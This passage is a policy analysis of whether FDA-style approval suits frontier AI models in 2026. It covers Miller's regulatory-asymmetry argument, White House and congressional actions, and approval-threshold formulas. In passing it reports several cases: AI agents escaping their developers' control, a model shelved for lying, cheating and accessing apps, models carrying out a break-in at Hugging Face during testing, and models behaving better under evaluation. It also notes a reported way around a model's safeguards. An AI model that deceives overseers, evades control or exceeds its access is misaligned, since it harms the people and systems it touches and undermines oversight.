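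Marchand, who runs the Taxpayers Protection Alliance, attacked the reported plans the same day in the Washington Examiner and cited Miller by name. He quoted a 2007 passage in which Miller and the economist David Henderson wrote that a regulator unfamiliar with a new technology is too often "a fearful regulator". They said such an official applies old methods to new situations, slows every phase of clinical development and demands unnecessary tests to have "cover should anything go wrong". Bailey, Thierer and Chilson had not mentioned Miller.

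The passage adds unfamiliarity with a technology to Miller's usual explanation. That makes it a natural choice for opponents of AI licensing, since a new AI agency would have no experience of approving models. But if officials are fearful because they do not understand the technology, the agency could hire people who do. Expertise would help much less if officials mainly fear what Congress and the press will do to them after a bad approval.

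Marchand's evidence that the FDA is still too cautious is weak. He notes that it approved 46 new drugs in 2025, four fewer than in 2024 and about as many as a decade earlier, while the number of experimental drugs in testing rose from around 11,000 a year before the COVID-19 pandemic to more than 14,000 from 2022 onward. But drugs take years to get through trials, and firms never submit most of them for approval, so more drugs in testing after 2022 would not necessarily lead to more applications by 2025.

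He then imagines an AI agency refusing a medical service that could save many patients, on a hunch that the service would give somebody harmful information. This is Miller's Type II error applied to AI. The agency might also refuse services that give professional advice, to avoid upsetting industry groups and professional licensing boards. Officials would then be protecting established businesses, which is closer to capture than to fear of a visible accident. Neither example involves the cyberattacks Hassett was talking about, although an agency with power over one kind of risk could later claim power over others.

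Another reply from that month, *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe*, makes the asymmetry argument without mentioning Miller. It refers to the 2023 article on licensing and an "FDA for algorithms" as its writers' own earlier work. That article did not include the asymmetry argument, which had by then become central to their case. The reply describes the patients who die waiting as an "invisible graveyard" for which nobody blames the FDA. It adds that a delayed drug harms people with a particular disease, but a delayed frontier model "could slow or stop progress across the entire economy." In the formula for the approval threshold, that makes B, the benefit of a good product, very large. A supporter of licensing who fears a catastrophe will also give H, the harm from a bad product, a very large value, and the argument about blame doesn't show which is larger.

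The writers recall an exception, the 1988 protest at which more than 1,000 patients and activists demanded experimental AIDS treatments outside the FDA's headquarters. They also compare the 10 to 15 years it takes to develop a drug with the 10 to 15 months an AI model typically stays in use. That comparison needs correcting because the first figure, like Bailey's, includes years of research before the FDA's review begins. But even a review that met the ten-month target for standard drugs would last between two thirds and all of the time a model typically stays in use.

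The writers also raise objections that do not depend on officials' motives. They argue that large companies are better able than start-ups and university laboratories to pay lawyers and wait out long delays, and that requiring approval for AI models might violate the First Amendment because the models produce speech. Instead of licensing, they favor voluntary testing, shared standards and early access to powerful models for people who defend computer systems.

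### What the White House did

The administration soon chose a voluntary scheme as well. Görgen (2026), in *Trump Abandons 'FDA for AI' Proposal*, describes a leaked draft of the executive order, under which companies could give the government access to their most capable models for 90 days before launch. The draft stated that it did not authorize any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". President Trump was due to sign an order on 21 May but postponed it that day, saying it "could have been a blocker." Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and David Sacks, the president's former AI adviser, had each spoken to Trump in the hours before, according to reporting that Görgen cites.

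An order Trump signed on 2 June kept the voluntary framework but cut the period of government access from 90 days to a maximum of 30, according to *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies. For a model that stays current for 10 to 15 months, 90 days is roughly 20% to 30% of its life and 30 days is 7% to 10%, so the cut mattered to companies that expected to wait out the full period.

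The asymmetry argument seems to have had little to do with this outcome. Trump justified the postponement by saying he did not want to endanger America's lead over China. Sacks had argued that Chinese and other models would have advanced cyber capabilities within six months, so the government should strengthen American computer systems instead of restricting American companies. Both arguments could be right even if regulators had perfect incentives.

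After the licensing proposal ended, companies still weren't free to release what they liked. According to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), the government froze Anthropic's most powerful models in June with an export-control order, and the company spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release without any established procedure. OpenAI, hoping to avoid the same treatment, at first limited its GPT-5.6 model to government-vetted partners, then released it publicly in July after negotiations and testing with the Commerce Department. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called the crackdown on Anthropic "a bit of a wake-up call" and wanted a sturdier system of oversight.

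The administration had just held back two companies' models when Sriram Krishnan, the departing White House adviser on AI, told the Financial Times on 3 July that "There will not be an FDA for AI." In remarks quoted in PYMNTS's *White House Adviser Says Trump Won't Create 'FDA for AI'* (2026), he said a central agency would put "sand in the gears" of progress. Opponents of licensing usually compare it with a market in which companies decide when to release a model. By the summer of 2026, it could also be compared with a system in which officials could stop a release at short notice, with no published standard or deadline. A hold of two and a half weeks is short compared with a drug review, but a company could not know in advance how long the next one would last.

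### Hinton's proposal and the MONITOR Act

Pressure for binding rules grew in September, after a summer in which AI agents had escaped their developers' control. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, Consumer Reports and other organizations wrote to the Senate asking for "mandatory, binding, and enforceable safety standards" and compulsory independent audits, but not for licensing as such (ARI, 2026). Three days earlier, California senator Schiff (2026) had made a similar case in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*. He wrote that Congress had already failed to regulate social media and praised the idea of placing independent monitors inside AI companies.

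Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose research underlies modern AI, went further in a podcast interview broadcast on 6 October and called for an approval system like the FDA's (Shibu, *He Helped Create Modern AI*, Entrepreneur, 2026). Hinton said that a drug company can't just make a new drug and sell it. It has to persuade the FDA, which takes a lot of work and costs about a billion dollars, and he said AI should face at least that sort of requirement. IT之家 published his remarks in Chinese translation in *“AI教父”辛顿提议AI行业建立FDA式审批机制* (2026). Hinton mentioned the expense of drug approval to show how seriously society takes drug safety, whereas Miller and his allies cite it as a reason for reform.

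Hinton feels urgency because he thinks AI is improving quickly. He guessed that things could be much worse within a year or two, partly because people were using AI to improve AI. According to Huxiu's *Hinton最新访谈* (2026), he had just attended a closed briefing for senators and came away slightly more optimistic, though he noted that the senators who came were already more concerned about AI than most. If he is right about the timing, waiting for more evidence before creating a regulator is also risky. But if the models are safe, rapid improvement also means that each month of delay does more harm.

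On 3 December Senator Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act, described in the press release carried by Targeted News Service as "much-needed oversight over the most advanced--and most dangerous--AI development". The bill would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model, which Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) call a "full-on licensing regime" in *The strongest AI bills yet*. They add that it would in effect formalize what the Trump administration was already doing. As of early December, neither the bill nor its two main rivals, the FRONTIER Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act, had become law. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models.

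Miller's asymmetry argument applies most directly to the MONITOR Act's requirement for approval. An official who must approve each model is a gatekeeper in Cohrssen and Miller's sense, able to stop a release by doing nothing. If a company could release a model unless the regulator objected, as with drugs under the 1938 law, an official would have to act to stop it. Officials would still feel some pressure toward caution, because they could fear blame for a disaster they failed to prevent, but they would have to make and defend a decision each time they held a model back.

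### Miller's own writing on AI

Miller's own articles on AI are friendlier to regulation than Marchand's use of his argument suggests. In August 2023, three months after the Senate hearing, Miller (2023) called himself "an AI fan" in *The Brave New World of AI*. He had recently had a colonoscopy in which the doctor used GI Genius, a device that marks possible growths on the camera's video. In a trial with 700 people, doctors using it found confirmed precancerous growths or cancers in 55.1% of patients, compared with 42.0% in standard colonoscopies. Miller does not discuss licensing or the two errors in the article.

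Miller was less comfortable with agentic AI, which can act as well as produce text or analysis. In *The Media and I*, Miller (2025) recalled a friend who had nearly fallen for a fake email that seemed to come from her boss, and worried that criminals could exploit such systems. He concluded that "we must tread carefully" but did not propose a particular rule.

In his clearest statement on regulation, *AI Plays Vital Role in Medical Imaging, and is Already Effectively Regulated* (July 2025), Miller praised the FDA's "exemplary" oversight of AI devices for medical imaging. The agency reviews their safety and effectiveness before sale and monitors them afterward, and by his count it had authorized more than 500. He opposed further regulation of these devices because it might slow innovation. But he contrasted them with unregulated products such as ChatGPT, and he wanted Congress to focus on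 creating "any needed oversight" where AI posed new risks that were not yet controlled.

This is consistent with his earlier work. His plan for reforming the FDA kept the agency's final sign-off, so he never opposed every form of approval before sale. It is more surprising that he did not ask what harm the review of imaging devices had caused. Doctors presumably missed growths in some patients while GI Genius was awaiting authorization, and these patients are the invisible victims who usually concern him. His praise suggests he thinks an FDA review can strike a reasonable balance, at least for a device with a defined medical use that a firm can test in a trial.

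None of these articles applies the asymmetry argument to frontier models or takes a position on licensing them, and Miller does not appear to have done so since. He writes that other AI applications may need "guardrails", which could mean anything from a duty to report accidents to approval before release. Marchand's conclusion that the government should not vet frontier models is therefore his own, and he draws it from a passage that Miller and Henderson wrote about drugs.

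## Whether the argument carries over from drugs to AI

One premise of the asymmetry argument holds for drugs but may not hold for AI, because delaying a model hurts different people than delaying a drug does. A harmful model could also do far more damage than a harmful drug.

### Who notices a delay

In June 2026 GPT-5.6 became the first model whose launch the US government asked an American AI company to restrict in advance, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). Chinese companies faced no such limit. Objections followed within days. In Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026), David Sacks warns that the country would abandon its pro-innovation strategy "at our peril", and the venture capitalist Paul Kedrosky calls the news "hugely bearish" for investors. Few delayed drugs have defenders like Sacks and Kedrosky, whose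 complaints are the kind of pressure against caution that Miller thinks drug regulators lack.

The administration seems to have felt pressure over the delay. When the wider release went ahead in July, a White House official denied that the government had cleared it. "No such permission is required or granted," the official said in a statement quoted in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), adding that decisions about timing "rest entirely with the companies." An official who expected no complaints about a delay would have had less reason to deny responsibility for it. But the denial was also legally convenient, because Trump's June order ruled out mandatory licensing. Under a licensing law, officials could not leave the decision to the companies.

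People notice most when they lose something they already use. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic apologized to its customers, disputed the government's evidence and objected to the recall of a model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people." Miller says drug companies rarely complain so openly.

People miss a model less if it was never released. On 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). News coverage made this delay visible, but the headline *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) was about the model's misconduct rather than the work it could have done. OpenAI also made the decision itself, so the case cannot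 show whether the public would blame a regulator for the same caution.

Critics of licensing can accept that people notice delays and still say that most of the losses stay hidden. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* lists uses of AI such as flagging rare diseases and matching patients to clinical trials. A patient could not know that a delayed model would have caught their disease. Companies and investors do complain, but about lost revenue, which is a poor guide to benefits such as scientific discoveries that other people can use for free. A delay to a start-up's model would probably also attract less attention than a delay to OpenAI's. Still, the premise that harm from delay is hard to see is weaker in AI than in medicine, at least for the best-known companies.

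### Which harms officials would answer for

The asymmetry argument also assumes that officials are blamed for Type I errors. That is most plausible when harm is sudden and investigators can trace it to one model, as with a cyberattack on a hospital. The order against Anthropic fits this pattern. Sexton (2026) writes in *Check Before Launch*, a paper for the think tank Third Way, that the order followed another company's report of a way around Fable 5's safeguards, not a systematic evaluation. Anthropic said the technique had exposed only minor, already known software flaws, which other public models could also find. If so, officials overreacted to a risk that would have looked bad in the press. But Sexton also raises the possibility that the administration was punishing Anthropic after their earlier falling-out, which fear of blame would not explain.

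Other harms would be hard to blame on any one official. If several companies' models gradually make fraud easier or weaken people's skills, no single approval is the cause. If the damage takes ten years to appear, the official who approved the model may have left. Fear of blame gives officials little reason to be cautious about such harms, and might even lead them to focus on smaller risks that reporters would recognize.

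Catastrophes are a harder case. Wiener (2016), in *The Tragedy of the Uncommons*, argues that governments tend to neglect rare catastrophic risks because people judge danger by events they can remember, their concern does not grow in proportion to the number of victims, and the threat of punishment deters too little. Rendall (2022), in *Nuclear war as a predictable surprise*, argues that each government may leave the risk of nuclear war to its successors, although disaster is inevitable in the long run if nobody acts. If a disaster has a 1% chance of happening each year, the chance over 50 years is about 39%, but an official who serves for four years faces only about a 4% chance that it happens during their term.

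There is also a limit to how much an official can lose, so a disaster 250 times worse than a bad drug would not be 250 times worse for the official's career. On the other hand, officials and their families would be caught in the catastrophe too, and many officials presumably care about the public. AI risk has also been so prominent in 2026 that an official might dread being remembered for approving the wrong model. Nobody has had to approve frontier models under a licensing law, so there is no record of which motives would be stronger.

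### The threshold when the possible harm is enormous

The formula for the approval threshold, bB / (bB + hH), shows how much this matters. Keep the benefit of a good product at B = 100, as in the drug example, but raise the harm from a bad one from 400 to H = 100,000. The threshold then depends on how much of each loss the official feels:

| Share of lost benefit felt (b) | Share of harm felt (h) | Approval threshold |
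|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.1% |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.01% |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1% |
| 0.1 | 0.004 | 2.4% |

An official who feels both losses in full uses the public's threshold of about 0.1%. One who feels only a tenth of the lost benefit uses about 0.01%, so the bias Miller describes remains and still causes a large loss of benefit. This official would reject a model with a 0.05% chance of being harmful, although approving it would bring an expected gain of about 50, the same amount that the biased regulator gave up in the drug example.

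The bias would be harder to detect in AI licensing than in drug approval. In the drug example, where the right threshold was 20%, refusing a product with a 1% chance of being harmful would be plainly overcautious. Refusing an AI model with the same 1% chance would be correct, because approving it would bring an expected loss of about 900. To catch a biased official, a critic would have to find refusals of models with a 0.01% to 0.1% chance of being harmful, and no existing test can measure risk that precisely.

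The bias disappears if officials discount harm as much as delay (third row of the table). In the fourth row, h is so low that the official feels no more blame for a catastrophe than the drug official felt for a bad drug (0.004 × 100,000 = 400). This official approves anything with less than a 2.4% chance of being harmful, a threshold about 24 times too high. Fear for their careers could therefore make regulators too lenient about catastrophic risks, even though it makes them too strict about drugs.

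Critics reply that a figure like 100,000 is speculative. Castro and McLaughlin of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, argued in 2019 that "speculative concerns" should not hold back AI's "concrete benefits". The public's threshold rises to about 9% if H is only 1,000, or if H stays at 100,000 but B is 10,000, so critics can argue either that the harm is smaller or that the benefit is larger. But the benefits of an unreleased model are forecasts too. Carpenter and Ezell take a middle position. They write that imagining the end of the world does not justify the most restrictive rule, and that regulators should consider how people would respond to a danger as it developed. They also warn against assuming that nothing worse can happen than what has happened before.

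### Precaution and innovation

This dispute is often framed as a choice between two principles. Under the precautionary principle, as governments adopted it at Rio de Janeiro in 1992, scientific uncertainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. Under the innovation principle, which a European industry group has promoted since 2013, lawmakers should assess fully how their rules affect innovation. Kaivanto (2025), in *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle*, argues that their weak forms are compatible, because both require a regulator to consider the harm of wrongly blocking a product as well as the harm of wrongly allowing one. (Kaivanto calls these type I and type II errors, respectively, the reverse of Miller's usage.) The principles conflict only in stronger forms, when one side refuses to trade off its own concern.

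Kaivanto's model adds something that the threshold formula leaves out, which is the quality of the test. Each product gets a risk score, and harmful products tend to score higher than safe ones. The regulator should block a product when

(chance of this score if harmful) / (chance of this score if safe) > [(1 − p) × B] / [p × H],

where p is the probability of harm before the test. With B = 100, H = 100,000 and p = 1%, the right-hand side is about 0.1. The regulator should therefore approve a model only if its score is at least ten times as likely to come from a safe model as from a harmful one.

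How many safe models can pass depends on how well the test separates them from dangerous ones. Suppose the scores in each group follow a bell curve. If the two averages are one standard deviation apart, under the formula an unbiased regulator would block about 97% of safe models. If they are three standard deviations apart, the figure falls to about 23%. An official who counts only a tenth of the benefit lost by blocking a safe model would block nearly all of them with the weaker test and about 52% with the stronger one. Replacing a biased official with an unbiased one therefore changes little when the test is poor, but matters more as tests improve.

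Kaivanto recommends waiting and monitoring in uncertain cases. One way to do this is a regulatory sandbox, in which a company tests a product for a limited time and on a limited scale while the regulator watches. The limits cap the possible harm, and the company and the regulator learn how serious each of the two errors would be. Kaivanto thinks this suits a particular application of AI but not a general-purpose model, which has so many uses that nobody can list the consequences of each error in advance. Interest groups would also dispute any estimates. Two people could accept both principles and still disagree about licensing because they put different estimates into the same formula.

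### The conditions that approval regulation needs

Some objections to licensing AI would apply even if officials correctly weighed the harm of approving a dangerous product against the harm of delaying or rejecting a good one. Carpenter and Ezell, for example, argue that approval regulation works for drugs because of conditions that frontier AI often does not meet.

Drug approval depends on an identifiable product. A drug's molecule is the same in the pharmacy as in the trial, so results from thousands of patients are all evidence about the same product. Developers and users can retrain an AI model or connect it to new tools after approval, and either change may alter what it can do. The regulator would have to decide when a modified model counts as new and which earlier test results still apply to it.

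Approval regulation also needs an identifiable firm to hold responsible. A drug has a sponsor who prepares the application and answers for it. The company that puts an AI model into a product may not have built it, and may lack the information to test it properly. In 2024, the main developers were well known, and the rising cost of training suggested that there would be few of them. But Carpenter and Ezell warned that year that more efficient methods could let many smaller organizations build or modify powerful models.

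Carpenter and Ezell consider the difficulty of measuring risk perhaps the most important obstacle. Researchers know that drugs can damage the liver, and how to detect the damage and estimate its probability. For frontier AI, nobody has a full list of the possible harms, let alone their probabilities. Developers use red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave, but testers tend to look for problems they have already imagined. They compare this to the stress tests that regulators ran before the 2008 financial crisis, which did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. Models may also behave better during a test than in use. The regulator therefore does not know p in the threshold formula. Both fearful and conscientious officials could then always find a reason to ask for another test.

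Finally, the regulator must be able to see development and testing. A company has to register a drug with the FDA before trying it on people, and it would struggle to sell a secret drug because insurers would not pay for it. An AI company can train a model and use it internally without telling anyone, although the largest training runs need so much computing power that a regulator could detect them through data centers. Carpenter and Ezell note that American agencies employ more than 60,000 bank examiners and that nothing similar exists for AI. Drug oversight also has gaps. Five years after the FDA approved its new drugs of 2008, companies had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 commitments to study them further.

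A rule that applied only at release would also have missed the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, because OpenAI's models carried it out during internal testing (MacRumors, 2026).

*Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal based on how the US government certifies aircraft, would require a company to get permission before starting a very large training run. During training, the regulator would set the requirements for release and the company would plan tests to meet them. *Certified Safe* argues that AI suits approval regulation better than Carpenter and Ezell suggest, because few companies can afford to train such models and they all follow similar steps. But it acknowledges that companies might use unapproved models internally, and that nobody yet has a complete list of safety requirements or reliable tests for them.

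Regulation might help to create the missing conditions. The AI Now Institute cites the legal scholar Amy Kapczynski, who has written that little was known about how drugs worked until an agency gave companies a reason to find out. Carpenter and Ezell think regulators could learn from lighter rules first, as the US government did with drugs. A 1906 law let it remove products from the market, decades before it could block them in advance. But they say this gradual approach is dangerous if the worst harm comes early and is hard to reverse. Strict American rules also wouldn't necessarily drive development abroad. European drug regulators moved toward American strictness, though Carpenter and Ezell still think AI would need more international coordination than medicine does.

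### Remedies for a biased regulator

If Congress requires approval for AI models, it could try to correct officials' incentives in the same law. The simplest remedy is a deadline. The 1938 drug law gave the FDA 60 days to reject a drug, and Congress extended this to 180 days in 1962, according to *Certified Safe*. A deadline does most to prevent delay if a company may go ahead when the regulator misses it. But the record of drug approval suggests that officials who are short of time may let more risks through, and with H at 100,000, one harmful model would cancel out the benefits of a thousand good ones. Sexton suggests a time limit on decisions to block a model, so that an official would have to justify a refusal again when it expired.

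A regulator would also need enough staff to meet any deadline, and without more evaluators, even a fair-minded one would be slow. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department office that tests frontier models, has a budget of $15 million. Sexton wants Congress to provide at least $100 million a year.

If regulators published their reasons, it would be easier to tell bias from honest caution. After the government held back Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, complained that nobody knew what had made the models too dangerous to release or what would make them safe enough. Cato opposes FDA-style approval but called this informal system "somehow worse", because under a formal one the government would have to explain its decisions and let companies appeal. Anthropic, which wants the government to be able to block unsafe models, also wants the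 process to be "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts."

If officials had to publish their estimates of the risk and of the benefits lost to delay, outsiders could see whether they had considered both. Some of the evidence would have to stay secret, since a detailed account of a security flaw would help attackers. Officials who fear blame could also use the written reasons as another way to protect themselves.

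Staged release changes the decision rather than the official who makes it. In September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra first to a limited set of organizations, and paying customers were to get it "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), while a small group of trusted testers kept sole access to its strongest cybersecurity capabilities. Suppose a first stage cuts the possible harm from 100,000 to 1,000 and the benefit from 100 to 10. The public's threshold for that stage is then about 1% instead of 0.1%, so the regulator can let some people use a model while it gathers evidence about wider release.

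The calculation assumes that the limits hold, but they would fail if someone stole the model or if the model escaped its developers' control. Officials could also leave a model in the first stage indefinitely or give early access to favored companies, so staged release works better with a deadline and published rules.

Private certifiers would bring in competition, as in Miller's plan for drugs. The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in July 2026, would have the government license private auditors to check AI companies' safety claims. Sexton thinks these auditors could balance safety with commercial needs and might protect decisions from political interference. But the AI companies would pay them, so they would have the same reason to be lenient as Miller's certifiers, and Sexton warns that a badly designed system could turn them into rubber stamps. This danger is greater for AI than for drugs,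 because a lenient auditor is harder to catch when nobody agrees on what makes a good test.

Under the bill, an auditor who found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary could then suspend the model. As in Miller's plan, the final decision would stay with an official who could fear blame. If the government assigned auditors to companies and paid them from a common fund, companies could not choose a lenient one, but competition would no longer push auditors to work quickly.
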